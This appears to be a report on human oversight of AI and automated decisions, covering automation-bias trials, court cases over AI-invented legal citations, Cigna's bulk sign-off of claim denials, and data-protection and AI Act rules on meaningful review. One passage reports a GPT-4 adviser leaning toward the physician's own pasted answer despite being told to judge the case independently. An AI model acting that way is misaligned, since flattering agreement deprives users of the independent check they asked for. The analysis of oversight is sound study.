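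The Swedish result is compatible with the experiment in which British readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. Swedish readers may have missed some cancers in the same way, but the totals already include any such losses, and the gains were larger. The trial had experienced readers, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, so a clinic with beginners might do less well. In a prospective study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each examination, detection also rose with AI support, from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

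Some evidence from live work with language models is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's support in their consultations with the notes of physicians who worked without it. The two sets were hardly distinguishable in a statistical test, which suggests that the physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. The comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

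### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's should make them less likely to substitute its answer for their own judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this order in a randomized trial with 70 US physicians, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case, while the other consulted it after writing down their own assessment.

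Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. Working alone first also took about 92 seconds longer per case, excluding physicians who had not followed the instructions.

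The researchers planted no errors, and the AI was usually right. The trial therefore measured the drawbacks of forming a view first but provided little evidence of how many wrong recommendations this safeguard would stop, so it doesn't show that the safeguard is a waste of time.

Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers noticed that the system's opinion seemed to lean towards theirs, although its instructions told it to analyse the case independently. A firm could easily make the same mistake, so one that wants an independent second opinion should leave the adviser's own answer out of the prompt.

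In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) included wrong AI answers in their experiment. They gave 46 physicians who worked in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it uses. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

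In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). That is better than any group of radiologists did against wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, and the physicians' forming a view before seeing CORA's answer may be part of the reason. But the tasks were very different, and no group in the dermatology study saw CORA's answer first, so the comparison is only suggestive.

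More scepticism would not necessarily have helped these physicians. In 171 cases they were initially wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of those they did not adopt its answer. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one of CORA's only 17 times. A warning that made them distrust all of CORA's answers could have left them with fewer correct answers overall. They needed a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

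### Sources and explanations

Citations should provide this, because a reviewer can compare the answer with the cited passage. The dermatology study shows how well or how badly that can work.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Adopted CORA's correct answer after being wrong | Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
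| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always kept their own answer when they found no support for a wrong one, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought they had found support. Chanda and colleagues think the problem is passages that are about the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer. In client advice, a draft email might say that a bond fund has no sales charge and cite the fund's prospectus. If the prospectus says this about the shares sold to pension funds but the client is buying a different class, an adviser who follows the link will become more confident in a false claim.

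The figures for wrong answers rest on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not control how convincing the passages were. The physicians judged that themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have accepted the answer first and then read the passage generously. Chanda and colleagues recommend testing designs that indicate whether a source proves an answer or merely matches its subject. For the bond fund, that could mean showing the fee table line for the share class in the client's order.

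Explanations have worked less well. In the mammography experiment, the supposed AI displayed a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image), and the radiologists still followed its wrong suggestions. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Liu and colleagues conclude that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

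One reason is that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the AI has reached its result. Sánchez notes that they need not reflect how the model worked, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A reviewer who finds such an explanation convincing has learned little about whether the advice is right.

### Accountability for how the checking was done

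After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that people who feel accountable for their decisions may show less automation bias. The experiment did not test this, and a wrong rating had no consequences for the radiologists or any patient. A broker or doctor who could lose a licence might take more care. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* offers some indirect support, since more motivated searchers missed fewer rare targets.

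Licensed professionals already answer for the advice they sign, but this accountability works poorly when errors are rare. An adviser who signs 200 drafts without reading them will usually suffer no consequences, because nearly all the drafts were fine. Accountability for the process would instead require the adviser to show how they checked a draft, whether or not it was wrong.

Medical boards already expect doctors to have a reason for following an AI's recommendation. Sánchez describes a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol proposed that doctors also record why they followed or rejected it. The reason could not simply be that the AI made the recommendation. For the email about the bond fund, the adviser might write: "Fee schedule shows a sales charge; March note says client needs the money in autumn." The adviser would have to open both documents to write that honestly, but could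 click "reviewed" without opening either. The firm would also have to stop the drafting tool from filling in the reason, since a language model could quickly produce a convincing one.

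## Lawyers who signed filings with invented citations

The courts have provided a large, unplanned test of Dratsch's idea that accountable people check more carefully. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies it under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and is personally responsible for it. Yet since 2023 many lawyers have signed filings that cite cases a language model invented. Anyone with a legal database can look up a case in about a minute, the other side has a strong incentive to check, and the penalties are public. That lawyers still sign these filings suggests that personal liability alone is not enough to make professionals check AI drafts.

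### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely publicised example came from an injury claim against the airline Avianca in a New York federal court. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research and draft a response to Avianca's motion to dismiss. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the response without meaningfully verifying the authorities, according to Midpage's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. At least six of the decisions it cited did not exist. Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not find several of them, and the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented.

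Schwartz had assumed ChatGPT was "like, a super search engine", as Shin (2023) reported in *Humiliated lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting ChatGPT hallucinations in court*. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that the rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

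The software developer Simon Willison wrote about the case at the time and expected the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that expectation naive.

### Ayinde: a trainee, a charity and a client's own research

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales considered two sets of false citations together. The first came from a homeless man's claim that Haringey council should have housed him while it reviewed its decision on his case. The charitable law centre representing him hired a trainee barrister to write the legal grounds. Five of the cases cited in them did not exist, though one of them carried the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. The grounds also stated that the law required the council to provide housing during the review,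 whereas the statute says it "may".

The judgment makes it possible to follow the document through each pair of hands:

1. The trainee wrote and signed the grounds. She denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully.
2. She said that nobody in her chambers, the office she shared with other barristers, checked her written work. Her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision.
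3. A paralegal at the law centre handled the case under a solicitor, who ran the centre. They did not check barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to them that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist.
4. The council's solicitor looked for the cases and could not find them. The law centre asked the trainee for copies several times but never received any.
5. The trainee drafted a reply that dismissed the faults as "cosmetic errors", and asked someone at the centre to review it. The solicitor approved it on condition that "me" and "I" became "we".

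This is an unusually well-documented case of a solicitor approving work without checking it. By the last step, he had a letter stating that the cases did not exist, and he could have searched for them for free on the National Archives website. Instead, he changed the pronouns in the reply, which made the whole centre responsible for it.

The second claim, for £89.4 million, was against Qatar National Bank. The client did the legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor put it into a witness statement without verifying it. The court listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge handling the application. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against making the application, but had not pointed out the false citations. He had apparently assessed whether the application would succeed without checking its sources.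 Firms will overestimate how much checking they do if they assume that everyone who reads a document has verified it.

The High Court found that guidance alone was insufficient, because professional bodies had been warning about invented citations since 2023. It called for "practical and effective measures" from leaders of legal practices, such as managing partners and heads of chambers. In future cases, the court will ask whether those leaders met this responsibility. It did not specify which measures would be enough. In the United States, ABA Formal Opinion 512 had already told managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI.

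### Two firms that had policies

The same thing has happened at firms with far more money than a small charity with an unsupervised trainee. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI-invented material in an emergency motion, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The firm had rules and training on AI, but its lawyers had not followed them. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm's separate procedure for reviewing citations missed the errors. The opposing firm found them. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell's list of corrections ran to three pages.

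In a Delaware case, Leiske v. Kidd, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how the chair revised the brief with an AI search tool that the firm was still piloting. A junior lawyer and a paralegal then checked the citations, but the chair did not check the authorities himself before or after their review. In January 2026, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions.

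All the cited cases were real, so a reviewer who only looked up their names would have found nothing wrong. The signer's first correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. An editor can make that change without reading the judgments. Doctors in the patient messaging experiment similarly edited faulty drafts but left the errors in.

### What 2,334 cases can show

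Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions involving "hallucinations", the usual term for material that a language model invents. The database contained 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 1,333 by April 2026 (Mukunda, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*), and 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

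Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not established. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision.

Many of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a separate British collection, Lee (2026) classified 64% of 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Another 18% involved lawyers acting for clients, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Most of these entries reveal little about professional liability, because people without a licence cannot lose one. Still, by October 2025, Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, had identified 114 US cases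 in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers or paralegals.

The number of briefs known to contain invented citations can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% of them cite an invented case, and opponents and judges catch a quarter of those. That gives 50 known faulty briefs. Two years later, lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs, 1% cite an invented case, and opponents and judges catch half of those. The number of known faulty briefs has grown tenfold, to 500, while the error rate has halved.

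Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares more than 955 known US cases involving AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this leaves out undetected errors. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI and cases that ended before anyone filed a brief, so the one-in-41,000 rate is a poor measure of the risk in an AI-drafted brief.

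The number of recorded cases has been falling recently. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better AI tools. That is plausible, though *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent decline in invented citations over eight generations of ChatGPT models. The research included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models.

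The count for the latest quarters could also be low because Charlotin adds decisions as he learns of them. Another possible reason is that the errors are getting harder to spot. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a US federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. An opponent can spot an invented case when a search fails to find it, but has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument.

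The problem continued in England and Wales after the High Court's warning in Ayinde. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other trouble with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up.

### Penalties for signers, supervisors and firms

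Courts usually penalise the person who signed, but they are much less consistent about penalising supervisors and firms. The table compares three of the cases above with an Illinois decision reported in JD Supra's *The Perils of Blind Faith in Artificial Intelligence* and a Delaware federal court decision reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

| Case | Individual lawyers | Firm or supervisor |
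|---|---|---|
| Mata, New York, 2023 | $5,000, owed jointly by two lawyers and the firm | Jointly liable for the same $5,000 |
| Ayinde, England, 2025 | £2,000 and referral to the barristers' regulator | £2,000 for the law centre; supervising solicitor referred to the solicitors' regulator |
| Illinois, 2025 | $10,000 | Almost $50,000 |
| Leiske, Delaware, 2026 | $2,500 | Nothing |
| Delaware federal court, 2026 | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers; none for a third, who received the filing at the last minute | – |

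Some courts have punished individual lawyers much more severely. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, though she had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

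The Leiske decision shows how hard it is to judge a firm by its policies. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The judge treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances that excused the firm from joint responsibility. She did not order the lawyer who signed the filing to take an AI ethics course, because he had already taken several and led the firm's own training.

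Excusing a careful firm encourages other firms to write policies and train people, but it gives them less reason to find out whether the training works. The physicians' trial in Pakistan is a reason not to assume that it does. The Illinois penalty creates a better incentive, because a firm that is penalized for the errors it misses has to care about its detection rate. A court could also still give some credit for good safeguards but ask for evidence that they work, such as the results of a test with deliberately planted errors.

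### Why the threat of punishment may not lead to checking

Several of these lawyers relied on a colleague's work: LoDuca on Schwartz, the law centre on a barrister, and the signer in Delaware on a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Each arrangement would look like supervision on an organisation chart. Delegation is reasonable, since no partner can repeat all of a junior's research, but a second name on a document adds no protection if each person assumes the other has looked up the cases.

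Others may have believed that the software had done the checking. General chatbots caused most of the known problems, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), but specialist products also make mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* describes an author who admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw, a major legal database, without confirming them. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reported that legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17–33% of the time. A firm can avoid some of this risk by keeping its tool away from case law, as an English regulator required one AI-run law firm to do.

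Some people may not realise they are using AI. A senior prosecutor in England cited an invented case in 2026, and the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an ordinary internet search, according to the extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

Time pressure also matters. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency, the law centre had few staff and many cases, and the third lawyer in Delaware's federal court saw the brief only at the last minute. Liability increases the penalty for a mistake but doesn't give anyone more time to find it.

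Ordinary fines may also be too small, according to a rough calculation. Suppose a brief has 30 citations. Confirming that the cases exist takes half an hour, and reading enough of each to confirm what it says takes another four and a half hours. At $300 an hour, the first check costs $150 and the full check $1,500. If the lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance of getting caught with a false citation, the penalty has to exceed $15,000 to justify the first check on financial grounds, and $150,000 to justify the full one. Most of the fines in the table are below $15,000. Public embarrassment and the risk to a licence add a great deal to the penalty, but a lawyer who thinks the chance of getting caught is one in 10,000 may ignore those as well.

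Courts also tend to base penalties on how lawyers behave after someone finds the error. Castel found bad faith in Mata partly because the lawyers stood by the fake cases. Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 cases in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* and reported that judges often described admitting AI use as the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty. Leniency for a prompt admission is sensible because the admission saves everyone time, but it also means that lawyers who plan to apologise quickly risk less by not checking their citations.

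Lawyers can cite invented cases even after a direct warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that one of his citations was invented, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

### The case for keeping liability

The known cases show that liability does not guarantee that lawyers check citations, but without it they might check even less. The database cannot rule this out because it records only failures. A lawyer who looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it does not appear in any court decision, and thousands may do so every week because they fear a sanction.

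Lee warns against using the British figures to compare the error rates of lawyers and people who represent themselves. People who represent themselves make up most of the British entries and have no professional licence at risk, but they differ from lawyers in other ways too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they often lack access to legal databases and may not know that AI can invent cases. They might therefore make more mistakes than lawyers even if lawyers faced no penalties.

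Some evidence suggests that sanctions change what firms do after an incident. The solicitor at the Haringey law centre told his staff to check every citation from every barrister. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with other Philadelphia lawyers as a lesson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Sanctions can also compensate the people who did the checking, as the $39,000 award in New York did.

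*Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should represent that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated. The existing signature already covers this in general terms, but mentioning quotations explicitly might still help by reminding signers that looking up case names is not enough.

### Letters of advice have no opponent

Opposing lawyers found the errors in Mata, Ayinde, Leiske and the Sullivan & Cromwell case, and the court found them in the claim against Qatar National Bank. Judges can also catch errors that both sides miss. In May 2025, a judge looked up the 27 citations in a brief and found nine of them wrong in some way, according to Above the Law's *Law firms use artificial intelligence to earn very real 31k sanction* (2025). In all these cases, the lawyers' own checks had failed, and the errors were discovered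 only because someone else read the filing critically.

The High Court stated in Ayinde that lawyers must check AI research before using it to advise a client, just as they must before using it in court. But nobody on the other side will read a letter of advice and ask for copies of the cases it cites.

Suppose the trainee's mistake about the housing statute had appeared in a letter to the homeless client instead. The letter tells him that the council must house him during the review, so he turns down a friend's spare room, and the council then lawfully refuses to house him. He will probably blame the council, because he has no reason to check the letter against the statute. In the real case, the council's solicitor pointed out the error.

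## Bulk sign-off of insurance denials and the legal test of meaningful review

When a US health insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, the patient usually gets a letter with a doctor's name on it. Like a client reading a letter of advice, the patient can't tell how carefully anyone checked. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, to report that its doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

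The software behind these denials compared codes with a list, and the doctors signed decisions about paying for care that patients had already received. The software was not a language model and gave no advice, but the case matters for AI drafts because someone measured the sign-off, whereas most firms' records show only that an approval took place.

### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. As former employees described it to ProPublica, it works like this:

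1. Cigna draws up a list of the diagnoses for which it accepts each test or treatment.
2. The software compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis.
3. If the two don't match, the software marks the claim for denial.
4. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signs off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 denials took ten seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Cigna sent its directors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled.

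Signing off 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, or two months of full-time work for about 60 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Under the older process, a nurse and then a doctor reviewed a claim, and a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it would previously have paid, and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so the denials would have lost money if each had cost $200 to review properly.

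The speed of the sign-offs doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the list is medically sound and the codes are correct, a doctor who reads nothing will still sign a correct denial. In one case, Cigna wrongly refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through the company. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting a deficiency requires a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

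Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would never get a second look. In a follow-up article, ProPublica reported that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, were overturned. That figure can't be used as an error rate for PxDx, because those denials concerned requests for approval before treatment and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

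### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that nobody was denied care, since the reviews took place after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

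Cigna gave its fullest account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side summarised its case. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. Cigna also quoted ProPublica as reporting that PxDx simply let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. In the article, that sentence appears in a passage setting out Muney's view, so it is weak evidence that ProPublica, a critic, agreed with Cigna.

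Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd found that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

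Drozd had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about what the doctors did. He also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, could not pursue the remaining claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills, and they had no evidence to the contrary. This shows how hard it is for an outsider to prove how a firm reviewed a decision.

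A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Twelve days later, in a proposed *Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a schedule with arguments running until March 2027 on whether the two remaining patients can represent everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, Snyder v. Cigna, is under way in Connecticut.

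### State laws on who may deny a claim

California already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the patients are relying on that rule. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, passed in 2024, repeats the rule and adds others for software. An insurer's AI must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not itself deny care as medically unnecessary. The law came a year after the Cigna report, but it was probably a response to the wider practice, since other insurers faced similar complaints.

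Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed with their own laws in 2025, according to the American Medical Association, and Becker's lists seven more passed in 2026 (*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026). Several of these laws let insurers use AI to assist, but not as the sole basis for denying care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

An insurer could easily satisfy that principle on paper by arguing that a doctor's click, even after one second, means the software was not the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's law is harder to get around because, as Arcand (2025) reported in *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials*, it requires an "individual review" and "independent medical judgment" by a physician. Oklahoma, by contrast, has considered a bill that would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment, according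 to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

The definition of AI also matters, because a law that covers only "artificial intelligence" might miss software that checks codes against a list. Cigna says PxDx is not even an algorithm. Maryland avoids this problem by referring to "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", and its insurers must report every quarter whether they used one in an adverse decision. A further Maryland law lets the state's insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. The regulator can therefore notice a problem without knowing how doctors reviewed the claims.

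Some of these laws may not survive. KFF Health News reported that a December 2025 presidential order seeks to override most state regulation of AI.

### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

European law has dealt with token review for longer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions needed for a contract, but in those cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

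Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have applied this reasoning. In 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed decisions to block drivers suspected of fraud, but the court found the staff's role little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. On that reasoning, a flag from software like PxDx could count as the decision, even if a doctor formally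 signed the denial afterwards.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into statute. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The relevant part has been in force since February 2026. The Act also lets firms make more decisions without a human, provided they tell the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, and these would apply to a British equivalent of PxDx.

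The Act doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful, although ministers can make regulations to do so. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave more detail in its earlier *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. Under it, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and be able to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

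Client advice will usually fall outside both laws because the client makes the decision. An adviser who emails a recommendation to buy a bond fund, for example, has not decided anything about the client in the legal sense. But a brokerage could still use the test to judge whether its own reviews are meaningful.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the tool as well as the review. Under Article 14, companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

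Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed wrong recommendations.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

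Most AI-drafted client advice is not high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that recommends investments. It also covers tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not tools that help a lawyer advise a client. A medical drafting tool could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, which is more likely for software that suggests a diagnosis than for software that words a doctor's reply.

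Article 14 might not apply even to a system like PxDx used in Europe. Annex III includes decisions on public healthcare benefits, but for private health insurance it covers risk assessment and pricing, not claims handling.

### What separates review from a rubber stamp

Together, these rules suggest five things a regulator or court can look for. Cigna's process would do well on some and badly on others.

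| What to look for | Where it comes from | Cigna's medical directors |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | EU guidelines; ICO; AI Act | Could refuse to approve a denial, according to Cigna |
| Competence | EU guidelines; AI Act; California law | Doctors |
| Time | No minimum in the European rules; Drozd considered it in the Cigna case | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes |
| Information | EU guidelines; ICO | Codes, policy and basic claim details, according to Cigna; no patient file, according to former staff |
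| Evidence that results change | ICO | No public figure for flagged claims that directors declined to deny |

Authority and competence are the easiest parts of meaningful review to document, because a firm can point to a job description and a licence. They are also the least informative, since even a doctor with full authority to reject the software's output can't exercise it sensibly in 1.2 seconds.

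Evidence that reviewers changed results is more useful but easy to misread. Suppose a tool is wrong in two cases out of 100. One reviewer corrects both errors, while another misses both and wrongly changes two correct results. Each has overruled the tool twice. The German bankers who judged loans departed from the AI's recommendations in far more than 2% of cases without improving accuracy. If a tool is known to make mistakes, there is reason to doubt a reviewer who never changes its results, but frequent changes don't necessarily mean better review.

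### The human who absorbs the blame

Even a reviewer with time and authority may have little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compared people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

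One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the control room's design had misled them. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot returned control to the crew. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had left them with little practice flying the aircraft under such conditions.

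The same thing can happen to someone who signs AI drafts. A brokerage buys a tool and sets a target of 200 emails a morning, each of which an adviser must approve. When a client loses money, the records show that the adviser approved the email. The firm can discipline the adviser and arrange more training while keeping the tool and the target, so clients remain exposed to the same errors under the next adviser.

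Cigna's denial letters carried a medical director's name, and ProPublica published the names of three directors with their denial totals. The letters did not name the people who put a test on the list or designed the scorecards. These doctors may have had more choice than a pilot in a stalling aircraft, since they could have opened the files or refused to sign. But a director who read every file would have fallen far behind colleagues on the monthly scorecard.

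### When an oversight rule protects a bad tool

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies legitimise faulty tools without fixing them. Agencies and vendors can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

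An agency may approve a tool because of a safeguard nobody has tested. Suppose it is considering software that is wrong in 10% of cases. Officials approve it because they assume that reviewers will catch nine errors in ten, leaving 1% of cases wrong. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors, as the doctors checking replies to patients did, 6.7% of cases are wrong. The officials might have rejected the software if they had known this, in which case the promise of human review left people worse off.

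Reviewers also see one case at a time, but many faults are in the system. If PxDx wrongly leaves a diagnosis off its list, a careful director can approve one patient's claim, but the software will flag the next patient's too. Some faults, such as advice that changes with the client's gender, don't show up in any single case.

The Cigna case fits Green's argument well. Many states required a doctor to review denials made on medical grounds, and Cigna's denials carried a doctor's signature, which made the process look compliant until journalists obtained the timings. A former executive told ProPublica that some at the company thought the process might be in a legal grey zone, but that its lawyers had approved it. The Maryland Insurance Administration, a state regulator, said that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with its rules.

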